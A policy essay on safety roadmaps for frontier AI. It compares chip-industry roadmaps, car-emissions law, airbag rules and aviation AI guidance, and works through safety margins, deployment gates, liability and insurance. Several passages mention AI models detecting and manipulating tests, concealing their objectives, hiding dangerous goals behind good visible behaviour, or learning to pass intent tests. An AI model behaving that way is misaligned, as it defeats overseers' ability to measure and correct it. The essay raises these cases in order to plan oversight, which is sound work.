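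Roadmapping can also work from the technology up. Kerr, Phaal and Thams, in *Customising and deploying roadmapping in an organisational setting*, agree with Groenveld that planners should consider pull and push together, and describe how the toy company LEGO did so in its manufacturing operations. Before each workshop, LEGO's staff collected consumer trends and company ambitions for the top of the chart, and new technologies and skills for the bottom. Participants compared the two, then thought up ideas for the space between them, with time set aside to look for blind spots.

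An AI developer could do the same. Its safety staff would list the harms to prevent at the top of the chart, and its testers would list the newest model's unexpected abilities at the bottom. If an ability matched none of the listed harms, the developer would look for harms it could cause.

One of LEGO's complaints after its pilot workshop was that participants had explored individual ideas in detail, but nobody fed what they learned back into the overall picture. Anthropic seems to have done something similar with cyberattacks. It described Mythos Preview's hacking skills at length in April, but the policy it issued in July still had no threshold for them.

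The reply has a limit, though. LEGO misses out on a product if it overlooks an opportunity, but an AI developer that overlooks a hazard may not find out until the hazard causes harm. The developer therefore has to look for surprises much earlier and more often than a toymaker does, preferably before its own staff start using the model.

### A missed target can be made good later

In Garcia and Bray's account, the benefit of developing a technology faster is an earlier launch. A company that launches late loses sales, some of which it can win back. Chipmakers who reached a feature size a year late still sold the chips.

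A late safety measure can't undo harm done before it was in place. Amodei doubts that anyone will carry out a biological attack the moment it becomes widely possible. But he adds up the risk over millions of people and several years, and points out that the motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". Money would not repair the damage either. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

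#### How much margin is worth having

Being early has costs as well. Engineers who finish a filter a year ahead of time could have been doing something else, and a company that gains time by holding back a model loses revenue. Suppose that each month early costs one fixed amount and each month late costs another. Adding a month to the planned slack wastes an early month if the measure would have been on time anyway, and saves a late month if it would have been late. The best plan balances the two:

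early cost × (1 − *p*) = late cost × *p*

where *p* is the chance of being late. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = early cost ÷ (early cost + late cost)

The next table applies this to the earlier scheduling example, in which the slack had a standard deviation of 9.4 months.

| Cost of a late month, compared with an early one | Best chance of being late | Average slack to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | None |
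| 9 times | 10% | 12 months |
| 19 times | 5% | 15.5 months |
| 99 times | 1% | 22 months |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 29 months |

A company planning an ordinary product might be close to the first row, where it makes sense to aim for the expected date and accept being late half the time. A planner who did the same for a severe hazard would be nearly two years short of the margin in the fourth row.

The table can also be read backward, to work out how bad a manager must consider lateness for a given schedule to make sense. The original schedule in that example had four months of slack and a 34 percent chance of being late, which is the best plan only if being a month late is about twice as bad as being a month early. A manager who approves such a schedule for a weapons safeguard is giving very little weight to the harm, probably without noticing.

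A late month could plausibly cost 99 times as much as an early one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If holding back a model cost a tenth of that, an early month would cost $560 million, and a late month would have to cost about $55 billion. That is the expected cost of a 1 percent chance per month of a $5.5 trillion disaster, and COVID-19 probably cost the world economy more than $5.5 trillion. With a chance of 0.1 percent per month, the ratio would be about 10 and the best margin about a year. Nobody knows the true chance, but the margin isn't very sensitive to it. Raising the ratio tenfold, from 99 to 990, adds only seven months.

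The margin is much more sensitive to who bears the harm. Suppose that a late month does 99 times as much harm to the world as an early month does to the company, but that the company would suffer only a tenth of the harm from a late month. Its own ratio is then 9.9, and its best margin shrinks from 22 months to about 12. If it would suffer only a hundredth, its ratio is just below one, so even a perfect calculation would lead it to plan for no margin and could leave everyone else badly exposed.

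#### Why the formula still asks for too little

A penalty that rises in proportion to lateness is a fair starting point if each month brings the same small chance of an attack, but it is too small when the harm is irreversible.

One reason is that the worst event may happen on the first day of a delay. A thief who copies a model's weights during a week without proper security keeps them for good. If a month early is as bad as a month late, the best margin is zero. Adding a one-off loss equal to 100 early months for being late at all raises it to about 16 months.

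The danger also grows during the delay, because more people use the model and its developer keeps improving it. The sixth month without a safeguard is therefore worse than the first, but the formula gives both months the same weight.

The formula also uses averages, which make sense for a company with dozens of products because savings on some can offset losses on others. Savings can't offset a global catastrophe in the same way, because the catastrophe could make them useless. A company that holds back a model too early can still release it next month, but it may not get another chance to decide if it acts too late.

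None of this justifies an unlimited margin. If the harm from being late were infinite, the formula would imply that the company should never release anything, and people would lose the medicines and other benefits that AI might bring. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is a sensible question even if the company isn't an impartial judge of the answer.

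A more practical response is to make mistakes easier to reverse. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, restrict it to fewer users or switch off one function, so some safety measures can arrive late with consequences little worse than those of a product recall. The developer can then reserve the long time margins for measures that protect against irreversible losses, such as the theft of model weights.

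### A met requirement stays met

Safety teams have to keep meeting a target after they first reach it, whereas chipmakers could move on to the next one. Amodei writes that Anthropic regularly upgrades its filters for biological weapons content, even though they have generally been robust against sophisticated attacks.

The problem comes from changes in the model as well as from attackers. In its table of thresholds, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will keep meeting its standard for misaligned AI, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". In the filing that Nolan describes, the company told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. A developer could therefore become less able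 to meet a requirement even if its safety measure stayed the same and it faced no new attackers.

Planners in other fields deal with this through maintenance. To make sure that retesting happens, an AI roadmap could give every finished measure an expiry date. It could also include a target for repair time. If a new jailbreak defeats a filter every 180 days on average and the team takes 14 days to find and close it, the filter works for

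180 ÷ (180 + 14) ≈ 93 percent

of the time. Cutting the repair time to two days raises this to 99 percent, which may be easier than building a filter that lasts twice as long.

Maintenance works well for filters against biological weapons. Amodei is most worried about a model that guides an unskilled person through a complicated process for weeks or months, and a two-day gap in the filters is little help with that. Maintenance works badly for the security of model weights, because a gap of a few hours can be enough to steal them, and the theft is permanent.

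The two kinds of measure therefore need different schedules. A secure building finished 22 months early will still be mostly useful when a model reaches the threshold. A filter finished that early will have been tested against old jailbreaks on an old model, so its margin should include people free to rework it.

### The sponsor benefits from carrying out the roadmap

Garcia and Bray want a roadmap's leaders to come from the group that will carry it out and benefit from it. In a chip company, the same managers pay for the research and later sell the product. In an AI company, the managers who would have to hold back a model or move engineers to security also answer for sales. Anthropic admits in its policy that the work on its safety roadmap can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

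A large customer may oppose restrictions outright. Nolan recounts how Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump announced that he had told every federal agency to give up Anthropic's products, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. The company warned investors that other customers might delay or cancel purchases because of the dispute. These restrictions weren't part of Anthropic's safety roadmap, but they show that refusing a large customer can be expensive.

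Anthropic's corporate structure is supposed to provide a sponsor whose interests are closer to those of the outsiders who would suffer the harm. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors.

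It is hard to tell how much difference this makes. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests some investors might value the stock less because of the company's public benefit status, which they would do only if they expected that status to cost them money. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

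The company's behaviour is better evidence than its charter, but people interpret it differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies in the interest of AI safety. Calvin's complaints include $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and the new policy's retreat from unilateral pauses. Amodei replied with choices he considers good for safety but commercially costly, such as very strict biological filters, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He regards the computing deals and the research spending as ordinary business.

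Both lists can be accurate, because a company may spend a good deal on safety and still spend far more on capability. A roadmap needs to address what happens when a safety goal and a product need the same engineers in the same month. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has some power over this, since the job includes overseeing whether the policy has enough resources and checking major contracts against it. A safety roadmap probably needs a similar sponsor, with a budget that product managers can't borrow from.

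### Demand pulls every layer along

A company could not sell a 0.1-micron chip without the lithography to print it and the wiring to connect it, so chip sales paid for nearly everything below them on the semiconductor roadmap. The exception was environmental safety and health, a late addition to the roadmap, because a company could sell a chip without it. Similarly, a company can sell an AI model without most of the safety measures on an AI roadmap.

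Customer demand meanwhile pulls capability forward. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months because it was unsure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT. Anthropic could arguably have seized that opportunity first, and Amodei thinks the delay had real commercial consequences.

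The market pull now extends to the most dangerous threshold on Anthropic's list. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. That plan forecasts crossing the automated research threshold and presents this to investors as a business strategy. Chip planners would welcome demand for the top row of their roadmap, but here the top row is the hazard, and customers are paying to reach it sooner.

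Even executives who want to go slower have trouble doing so, partly because of the collective-action problem that Anthropic described. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's finding that the company's pace had doubled with Amodei's calls for a slowdown.

Demand can drive safety work if a company refuses to sell the product without it. While OpenAI was holding back Astra, every week without better safeguards cost it revenue. A deployment gate thus recreates the link between the layers, but only while the company keeps the gate closed. If a safety measure takes three years to develop, the lost revenue becomes a reason to open the gate before the measure is ready.

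### What customers do pay for

Customers do care about safety, although the argument so far may suggest otherwise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, reports that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win business from large firms. Many of the steps it took against catastrophic risk also made its models more reliable and easier to control, and most businesses want both. Kahn adds that Amodei's warnings about AI also serve as marketing, so a company that sells itself as safe has an interest in spreading this explanation. The explanation is still plausible, because a bank that lets an AI model handle its accounts has good reason to care whether the model follows instructions.

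Customers' wishes can also work against a safety measure. A developer can investigate misuse more easily if it keeps records of what users ask, but many customers would prefer it to keep nothing. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers poor by the company's standards, and he lists problems with how its Claude Fable model retains data among several likely causes. The others include unpopular earlier models and strong competition from Astra, so nobody can say how much revenue the data problems cost.

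Demand for resistance to misuse is narrower. A shop that puts an AI assistant on its website will pay for a model that strangers can't easily trick into handing out refunds or other people's addresses. Training against such tricks probably makes a model somewhat harder to jailbreak in general. But apart from bad publicity, the shop has no reason to care whether the model would help someone build a weapon. If customers did value the biological filters, Anthropic could charge for them, and Amodei would have less reason to count them as a loss.

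The table is a rough judgment of how far customer demand pays for each kind of measure.

| Safety measure | What a paying customer gains | How much of it demand pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Making models reliable and obedient | Fewer mistakes | Most |
| Protecting customers' data | Privacy, and easier compliance with the law | Most |
| Resisting tricks by strangers | Protection for the customer's own business | A good part |
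| Securing the model's weights | Little directly, but it shares many controls with data protection | The basic levels, not protection against top state hackers |
| Filtering out help with weapons | Almost nothing, and some wrongly blocked requests | Very little |
| Keeping records to detect misuse | Little, and less privacy | None; many customers would rather not have it |
| Finding hidden goals in a model | Nothing, as long as the model seems to behave | Very little |
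| Controlling internal deployment | Nothing | None |

The measures near the top protect the paying customer, and those near the bottom protect everyone else. A planner can test any row of a roadmap the same way by asking who loses if the measure is late. If the customer does, the measure will probably get money without much help. If the public does, the measure needs a separate budget and someone senior enough to defend it.

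Alignment falls on both sides of this line. Customers reward a model that behaves well where they can see it. A model with dangerous goals that it has learned to hide would also behave well there and sell just as easily. Commercial pressure may therefore steadily improve visible behaviour, and yield encouraging charts, without providing evidence about the model's underlying goals. In a passage Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei grants that the science of steering models has some commercial benefits, but expects the intensity of the race to make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks from AI acting on its own. He thinks only legislation can fix this.

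Internal deployment is furthest from any market because the only customers are the company's own engineers, who want the model as soon as possible.

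## What can take the customer's place

When no customer asks for a safety measure, someone else has to decide what it must achieve, set a deadline, and penalize delays. AI developers can impose these requirements on themselves through deployment gates, and legislators, regulators, courts, insurers and government buyers can impose them from outside. Other industries have tried most of these approaches, with very uneven results.

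### Gates that hold up a launch

If a company can't launch a model until its misuse filter works, a late filter delays revenue, so the managers who want that revenue have a good reason to give the filter team what it needs. The formula for the best safety margin shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose that finishing a month early costs the company $20 million, because its engineers could have been doing something else. Each month of delay costs $560 million in sales, the earlier estimate for holding back an Anthropic model. The best chance of being late is then

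20 ÷ (20 + 560) ≈ 3.4 percent

With the same uncertainty as in the earlier scheduling example, the company should plan for about 17 months of slack. It would choose this margin out of self-interest, even if it gave no weight to the harm.

This only works if the gate stays shut. If managers expect a 90 percent chance that someone will let a late model through, each month of delay costs them only $56 million on average, and their best margin shrinks to about six months. If they are sure the model will be let through, they have no reason to plan for a margin.

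A gatekeeper inside the company faces the same commercial pressure, as Karnofsky found at Anthropic. OpenAI wrote the standard that Astra had to meet and also judged whether Astra met it. An outside gatekeeper is more independent but may face pressure from a whole industry, as the US government did when it tried to cut pollution from cars.

### The Clean Air Act of 1970

California, which had the country's worst smog, began with a rule that would require pollution controls on new cars only after regulators had certified two devices that worked at a reasonable cost (Miller and Solomon, 2009, *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*). The state wanted two so that the first inventor would not get a monopoly. But the rule gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their own progress.

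In March 1964, the big carmakers said they could not meet California's new pollution standard until 1967. Three months later, the state certified four devices from independent firms, and this certification made the standard compulsory for 1966. In August, the carmakers said they had their own engine modifications ready for the 1966 models. They used none of the four devices, and many of the independent firms left the field. The US Justice Department later accused the carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to suppress competition in pollution controls, and settled the case in 1969.

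A law that required only proven safeguards would give AI developers the same incentive, because a company that demonstrated a much better filter would then have to use it.

In 1970 Congress switched to what regulators call technology forcing. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines this as setting a limit and a date that industry can meet only with technology that has proved feasible on an experimental scale but is not yet in wide commercial use. The Clean Air Act required 90 percent cuts in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by the 1975 model year, and in nitrogen oxides by 1976, but left the method to the carmakers. Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's chief sponsor, accepted that it might ask industries "to do what seems to be impossible at the present time".

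Phil Myers, president of the automotive engineers' society, supported the law because individual buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, as he wrote according to Johnson in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*. The same reason applies to AI filters. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

The government enforced the limits with a gate, requiring certification before carmakers could sell a new model. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if this was essential to the public interest, the carmakers had tried in good faith to meet them, and the technology was unavailable.

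#### The first delay

In May 1972, William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused five requests for a suspension. Four American carmakers appealed, and in February 1973 a federal court told him to reconsider because wrongly refusing a delay would do more damage than wrongly granting one. New hearings opened on 12 March, and Chrysler ran an advertisement in the *New York Times* the next day.

The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints Ruckelshaus's reasoning. The leading technology was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that breaks down pollutants. Six of General Motors' newest test cars had completed the required 50,000 miles. Three met the limits at the end, and two more almost did. Ruckelshaus thought models making up 66 percent of sales would almost certainly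 pass.

Ruckelshaus's main worry was production, because the industry had never mass-produced catalysts for cars and would need more than ten million of them for the 1975 model year. Two companies that hoped to sell parts for catalysts warned about this against their own financial interest, and he took their warnings seriously. The carmakers gave similar warnings, but he might have ignored those on their own, since the carmakers wanted a delay.

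In April he granted the one-year suspension but set interim limits. Nationally, cars could emit 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, 83 percent less of each than an uncontrolled car emitted. In California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, he set limits strict enough to require catalysts on every passenger car, so the carmakers would learn to make catalysts on a small scale before they had to put them in all their cars.

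#### Later delays and the result

The Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975) reprints a *Science* article by Constance Holden. By March 1975 the carmakers had won two reprieves and were asking for a third, though they really wanted a five-year freeze. Congress amended the law in 1977. The limits below are in grams per mile, and the final dates come from Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*.

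| Pollutant | Uncontrolled car | Limit under the 1970 law | Original model year | Final requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 | 1975 | 0.41 in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 | 1975 | 3.4 in 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 in 1981 |

The limits took effect five or six years late, and the one for nitrogen oxides was two and a half times as high as Congress had first intended. But carmakers adopted catalysts quickly. The share of new American cars that had them rose from zero in 1974 to more than 80 percent in 1975, although Ruckelshaus had thought that most models could meet the interim national limits without them. General Motors, which had resisted, put them in 85 percent of its cars. Because the catalysts cleaned up the exhaust, its engineers could tune the engines for better fuel economy.

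So the deadlines worked even though the carmakers missed them. But a partial result helps much more with air pollution than with some AI hazards. A filter that blocked 83 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon would do much less good than an 83 percent cut in a car's emissions, because an attacker can keep trying.

### Why exhaust limits succeeded and airbag rules stalled

Lee, Hounshell and Veloso compare the emissions law with a safety rule from the same year, which required automatic crash protection in the front seats of new cars by July 1973. The regulator had airbags in mind, and the same carmakers fought both requirements. General Motors offered airbags from 1974 to 1976 but gave up after selling only 10,000. Chrysler made them standard in its American cars in 1988, when buyers were more willing to pay for safety.

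Airbags protect the person who buys the car, so customer demand eventually got them into new cars when the rule had not. The law put catalytic converters, which mostly protect other people, into most new cars within a single model year.

One explanation, from an earlier study by David Gerard and Lester Lave, is that the EPA's deadlines were more credible. The EPA could grant only limited delays without Congress, whereas the road safety regulator could postpone its own dates. Lee and colleagues think this explanation leaves out how complex each technology was and how closely carmakers had to work with their suppliers. They counted 2,108 patents on emission controls and 6,357 on car safety from 1968 to 1998, and found that stricter safety requirements led to more safety patents. So carmakers and suppliers were inventing safety devices under the weaker rules, but drivers waited about fifteen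 years for airbags. AI roadmaps should likewise count a safety measure as finished only when it protects a model in use, even if researchers have already published the method.

Credible deadlines were only part of the emissions story. Several other conditions helped:

- **The requirement was measurable.** Regulators could test a car and read off the grams per mile.
- **The technology already existed in a rough form.** According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, the inventor Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter by the late 1950s.
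- **Somebody could profit from it.** The catalyst makers had a reason to finish the job and to tell regulators what was possible.
- **The regulator could check what companies told it.** The EPA issued subpoenas and found that Chrysler's own submission contradicted its warnings about dangerous catalyst failures.
- **The government also changed what the technology depended on.** Lead in petrol reduces a catalyst's efficiency, so regulators required unleaded fuel.

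California later set a requirement for technology that was further from ready. In 1990 it required zero-emission vehicles to make up a rising share of sales, eventually 10 percent, then scaled the rule back several times. Miller and Solomon credit the rule with speeding up work on batteries and hybrid cars, so it was useful even though it didn't achieve the sales it first required. A similar failure would be harder to accept for a safety measure that has to be ready before a model can cause a catastrophe.

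Deadlines can also favour the wrong solution. In 1974, researchers at Columbia, MIT and Harvard recommended postponing the final emission limits, arguing that carmakers would otherwise put their resources into catalysts instead of cleaner engines. A former EPA official replied that carmakers had been promising a better engine since the 1950s. A tight deadline for AI safeguards could lead developers to add filters to a finished model instead of working out how to train a safer one.

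Speed is a bigger obstacle for AI. Congress gave the carmakers about five years, and they needed eleven. In early 2026, Anthropic thought its models might cross its next thresholds within two years. A law can help in that time only if its requirements still apply as models change, which is more likely if it requires a level of security than if it requires a particular filter.

### Roadmaps that start from a hazard

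#### Nuclear waste

The US Department of Energy has to clean up the sites where it made nuclear weapons. According to Garcia and Bray, the department spent four months of each annual budget cycle building issue-oriented roadmaps from legal requirements, so the results fed directly into budget decisions.

Congress later asked for something closer to a technology roadmap. A House of Representatives report directed the Department of Energy to identify gaps in its clean-up technology and propose funding to fill them, according to the National Research Council's *Technical and Strategic Advice for the Department of Energy*. The department published a ten-year roadmap in 2008. The National Academies' *Advice on the DOE's Cleanup Technology Roadmap* describes how a committee of outside experts helped by rating each gap as high, medium or low priority.

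The department had legal duties and a public budget, but it still missed deadlines by years. At Hanford in Washington State, its plant for turning liquid waste into glass started up in October 2025, more than three decades after the 1989 agreement that first set dates for the clean-up. Technical difficulty explains much of the delay. But the department also had no product that could be kept off the market, as a carmaker did if it failed certification, and taxpayers paid for the delay.

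#### Chip factories and nanoparticles

The semiconductor roadmap did cover environment, safety and health. The ITRS summary for 2001 lists work such as using less energy, protecting workers from chemicals and cutting greenhouse gas emissions. But it mostly states these as general needs, whereas the lithography pages set numerical requirements, such as aligning printed layers to within 25 nanometres. One entry calls for quick ways to assess new chemicals so that factories can use them safely "without delaying process implementation". So the chipmakers were planning safety work to fit the production schedule, and the summary contains no rule for holding back a process if the assessment was late.

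Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, is a closer parallel to AI because researchers suspected hazards before they could measure them. In November 2006 Andrew Maynard and thirteen colleagues published five goals for safety research in *Nature*, each with a time limit. They allowed up to ten years for instruments to measure exposure to nanomaterials in air and water, up to fifteen years for validated toxicity tests, and twelve months for organised research programmes.

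Nobody was obliged to meet these dates. The US government published a research strategy in February 2008, about three months after the twelve-month target. That December, a National Research Council committee found that the strategy lacked essential elements such as clear goals and a plan of action, and the government issued a fuller one in 2011. Researchers and critics could measure governments against the goals, but companies could go on selling products containing nanomaterials while the research fell behind.

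#### AI in aircraft

The best existing example of a roadmap for AI safety is *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). One chart shows both the industry's forecast of when regulators will first approve each level of AI and the agency's schedule for guidance on how to show that such systems are safe.

| Level of AI | Draft guidance | Final guidance | First approvals forecast |
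|---|---|---|---|
| 1: assists people | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| 2: works alongside people | 2023 | 2026 | 2035 |
| 3: advanced automation | 2025 | 2028 | 2035, for supervised systems |

For supervised advanced automation, the plan leaves about seven years of slack between the final guidance and the first approvals. The draft guidance for level 3 appeared in June 2026 (EASA, 2026), at least five months late, but the slack meant that the delay did little damage. The agency had based its initial, aggressive timetable on forecasts from the large manufacturers, and that timetable helped it produce guidance early.

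Manufacturers also have a reason to want this work done, because they can't sell an aircraft system that no regulator will approve. A credible gate makes them customers for safety research. The agency admits that its staff may know less about AI than the companies they oversee, so it signs partnership contracts with companies to see new designs at the concept stage.

The US Federal Aviation Administration published its own roadmap in 2024. It gives no dates for any AI milestone, according to Weitering (2024) in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, so it isn't a roadmap by the European industrial managers' definition. The American agency may be more cautious about what it knows. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these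 systems with confidence.

Frontier AI developers have much less time than aircraft makers, and most of their models need no approval, but they could still copy the chart. Theirs would show when they expect each capability, when the test for its safety measure will be ready, and the slack between the two dates.

### Liability, insurance and government purchasing

#### Liability

Under liability law, a court decides after the harm what the developer should have done. The law sets no deadline, but a company that acts too late may have to pay for the harm that results. The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024 that covers software, including AI systems, and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Victims must show that a product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the maker was careless. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal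 on AI liability in 2025.

Liability is weakest for the largest harms. If a disaster costs $5.5 trillion and the responsible company is worth $1 trillion, the company can pay for only 18 percent of the harm, even if it loses everything. If a late month does 99 times as much harm to the world as an early month costs the company, the company's best margin is about 15 months instead of 22, which is still much better than no margin. But if victims also have only a one-in-ten chance of winning in court, the margin drops to between three and four months. Proving that a model caused a pandemic could easily be that hard, since the attacker would also have used books, equipment and help from other people.

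#### Insurance

An insurer could charge a company a yearly premium for this distant risk, and refuse cover if the company lacks proper safeguards. To set the premium, the insurer must estimate how often losses happen. It can do this for fires using thousands of past cases, but there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Some insurers are moving away from the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and Anthropic has warned investors about the insurance industry's limited capacity.

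Nuclear power offers a partial model. American law requires reactor operators to carry insurance, and if an accident costs more than the operator's policy covers, all of them have to contribute, up to a limit. Each therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the others. A similar pool for frontier AI would give careful developers a reason to press careless ones to improve, which the market doesn't do now. The public would still bear any losses above the limit.

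#### Government purchasing

A government can also be the customer when private buyers are missing. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, lists purchasing standards among the main ways states influence technology, along with technology-forcing rules and research funding. In the mid-1980s, when few private buyers could get cars with airbags, the US government ordered several thousand from Ford.

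Government purchasing requirements work best when the government needs the protection itself. US agencies already require cloud services to meet security standards. An agency that uses AI for secret work has good reason to want the model's weights well protected, but less reason to pay for filters that protect the public from other users.

Governments can also use their buying power for purposes other than safety. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War wanted fewer restrictions on the models' use. A developer that relies on government demand for safety would depend on the government's priorities staying the same.

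### Matching the pressure to the measure

The table gives a rough judgment of which substitute for a customer fits each kind of measure.

| Safety measure | What could best set the requirement and date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against help with weapons | A release gate with an outside test, repeated after launch | A new jailbreak can make a good result worthless |
| Security of model weights | A law with dated security levels, supported by government purchasing | Slow to build, and nobody has yet built the highest level |
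| Records and monitoring to detect misuse | Regulation that sets coverage and response times | Customers want privacy |
| Reliability and everyday misuse | Customers, liability and insurance | Little effect on rare catastrophes |
| Controls on internal deployment | Law, with inspections | The company can benefit from the model without selling it |
| Evidence about hidden goals | Nothing yet | Nobody knows what to measure |

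Security of model weights is the closest match to car emissions. RAND's security levels set a requirement without prescribing every method, and specialist suppliers could profit from meeting it. A law could also phase the requirement in, as Ruckelshaus did by starting with California. Developers would first have to keep only their most capable models in a highly secure facility, and would learn from running it before they had to protect everything else the same way.

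Filters suit a deployment gate because the company wants to launch and testers can attack a filter before launch. According to the National Research Council, American regulators now test cars that have been driven many miles and can order a recall if the emission controls have worn out. AI filters would also need testing after launch, but far more often, because an attacker can defeat one overnight.

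Internal deployment involves no public launch that could be delayed. One remedy would be to allow a later public release only if the company proves it had the required controls from the first day of internal use. Managers who skipped the controls would then lose sales months later. This would not affect a company that never meant to release the model, so a law would also need inspectors with access to unreleased systems.

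None of these arrangements yet works for evidence about a model's hidden goals. In 1970 Congress could require a 90 percent cut in carbon monoxide because engineers already knew how to measure it. Legislators can't set a similar target for hidden goals, a court would struggle to say what a careful developer should have found, and an insurer could not tell a safe model from a dangerous one. If a law required proof that a model had good intentions, developers would use whatever test was available, and their models might learn to pass it without having good intentions.

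Governments and companies can pay for research into better measurements, and a roadmap can set a date for proposing one. Until that research succeeds, binding requirements have to cover what people can already check, such as which systems a model can reach, how much of its activity is monitored, and how quickly the company can shut it down.

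## Shared industry roadmaps and their effect on the pace of development

Frontier AI developers work separately on many of the same safety problems. Each writes its own thresholds, builds its own tests and secures its own model weights, although a disaster at one company would hurt everyone. Chipmakers similarly duplicated one another's manufacturing research, and they dealt with this by drawing up one roadmap for the whole industry. AI developers could do the same, which would save effort and give suppliers a common set of targets. But the chip roadmap may also have sped up the technology's progress, and the same effect in AI would leave less time to prepare safety measures.

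### How the chipmakers worked together

The 839 experts behind the 2001 edition of the semiconductor roadmap worked in twelve international groups. Eight covered the stages of making a chip, from design to packaging, and the other four covered subjects that affect every stage, such as measurement, defects and environmental safety (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002, *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*). Each of the five participating regions also had its own groups, which sent one or two delegates to the international ones.

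The US Semiconductor Industry Association stayed in charge even after the roadmap became international. In the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, the association's George Scalise recalls that the organisers considered a structure like the United Nations, with a new leader every year, but decided it would be inefficient. The National Academies put the cost of the early US roadmap at about $1 million a year, which was low for the size of the process.

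Rivals could cooperate because they shared only precompetitive research, meaning work too far from the market to give any of them an advantage. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* describes how the 1994 roadmap divided its fifteen years. Companies would pay for their own work on the next two generations of chips. The whole research community would explore alternatives for the third and fourth, and universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead on anything later. Each generation lasted three years, so shared research began about six years ahead. The roadmap didn't choose between competing technologies, and nobody was responsible for meeting its targets.

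The last edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors came out in 2016. According to HPCwire, it forecast that conventional shrinking of transistors would become uneconomic in 2021. The industry association said only that its leaders wanted "new ways to advance semiconductor research". The IEEE, an engineers' society, started a broader successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems.

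### Whether the roadmap changed the pace

The main evidence that the roadmap changed the industry's behaviour is the move from three-year to two-year generations in the 1990s. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, links this move to the strategy Sematech adopted after William Spencer took over in 1992, which was to have its members introduce a new generation every two years. The roadmap was a crucial part of the plan because it let chipmakers and their suppliers agree on when each piece of technology had to be ready, and work harder on the pieces that might delay the rest.

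The industry did speed up. The table compares the 1994 edition's forecasts with the dates Kyu gives for Intel's processors.

| Feature size in the 1994 edition | Forecast for memory chips | Intel processors of about that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 microns | 1995 | March 1995 |
| 0.25 microns | 1998 | January 1998 |
| 0.18 microns | 2001 | October 1999 |
| 0.13 microns | 2004 | July 2001 |
| 0.10 microns | 2007 | May 2004 |
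| 0.07 microns | 2010 | January 2006 |

By the last row, Intel was about four years ahead of the forecast. The comparison is rough because the roadmap's dates were for memory chips, and processors were catching up with memory at the time. The 1999 edition forecast that the two would reach the same half-pitch in 2015. Two years later, Allan and colleagues expected it in 2004. This eleven-year shift shows that the 1999 forecast was poor, but not whether the roadmap caused the change.

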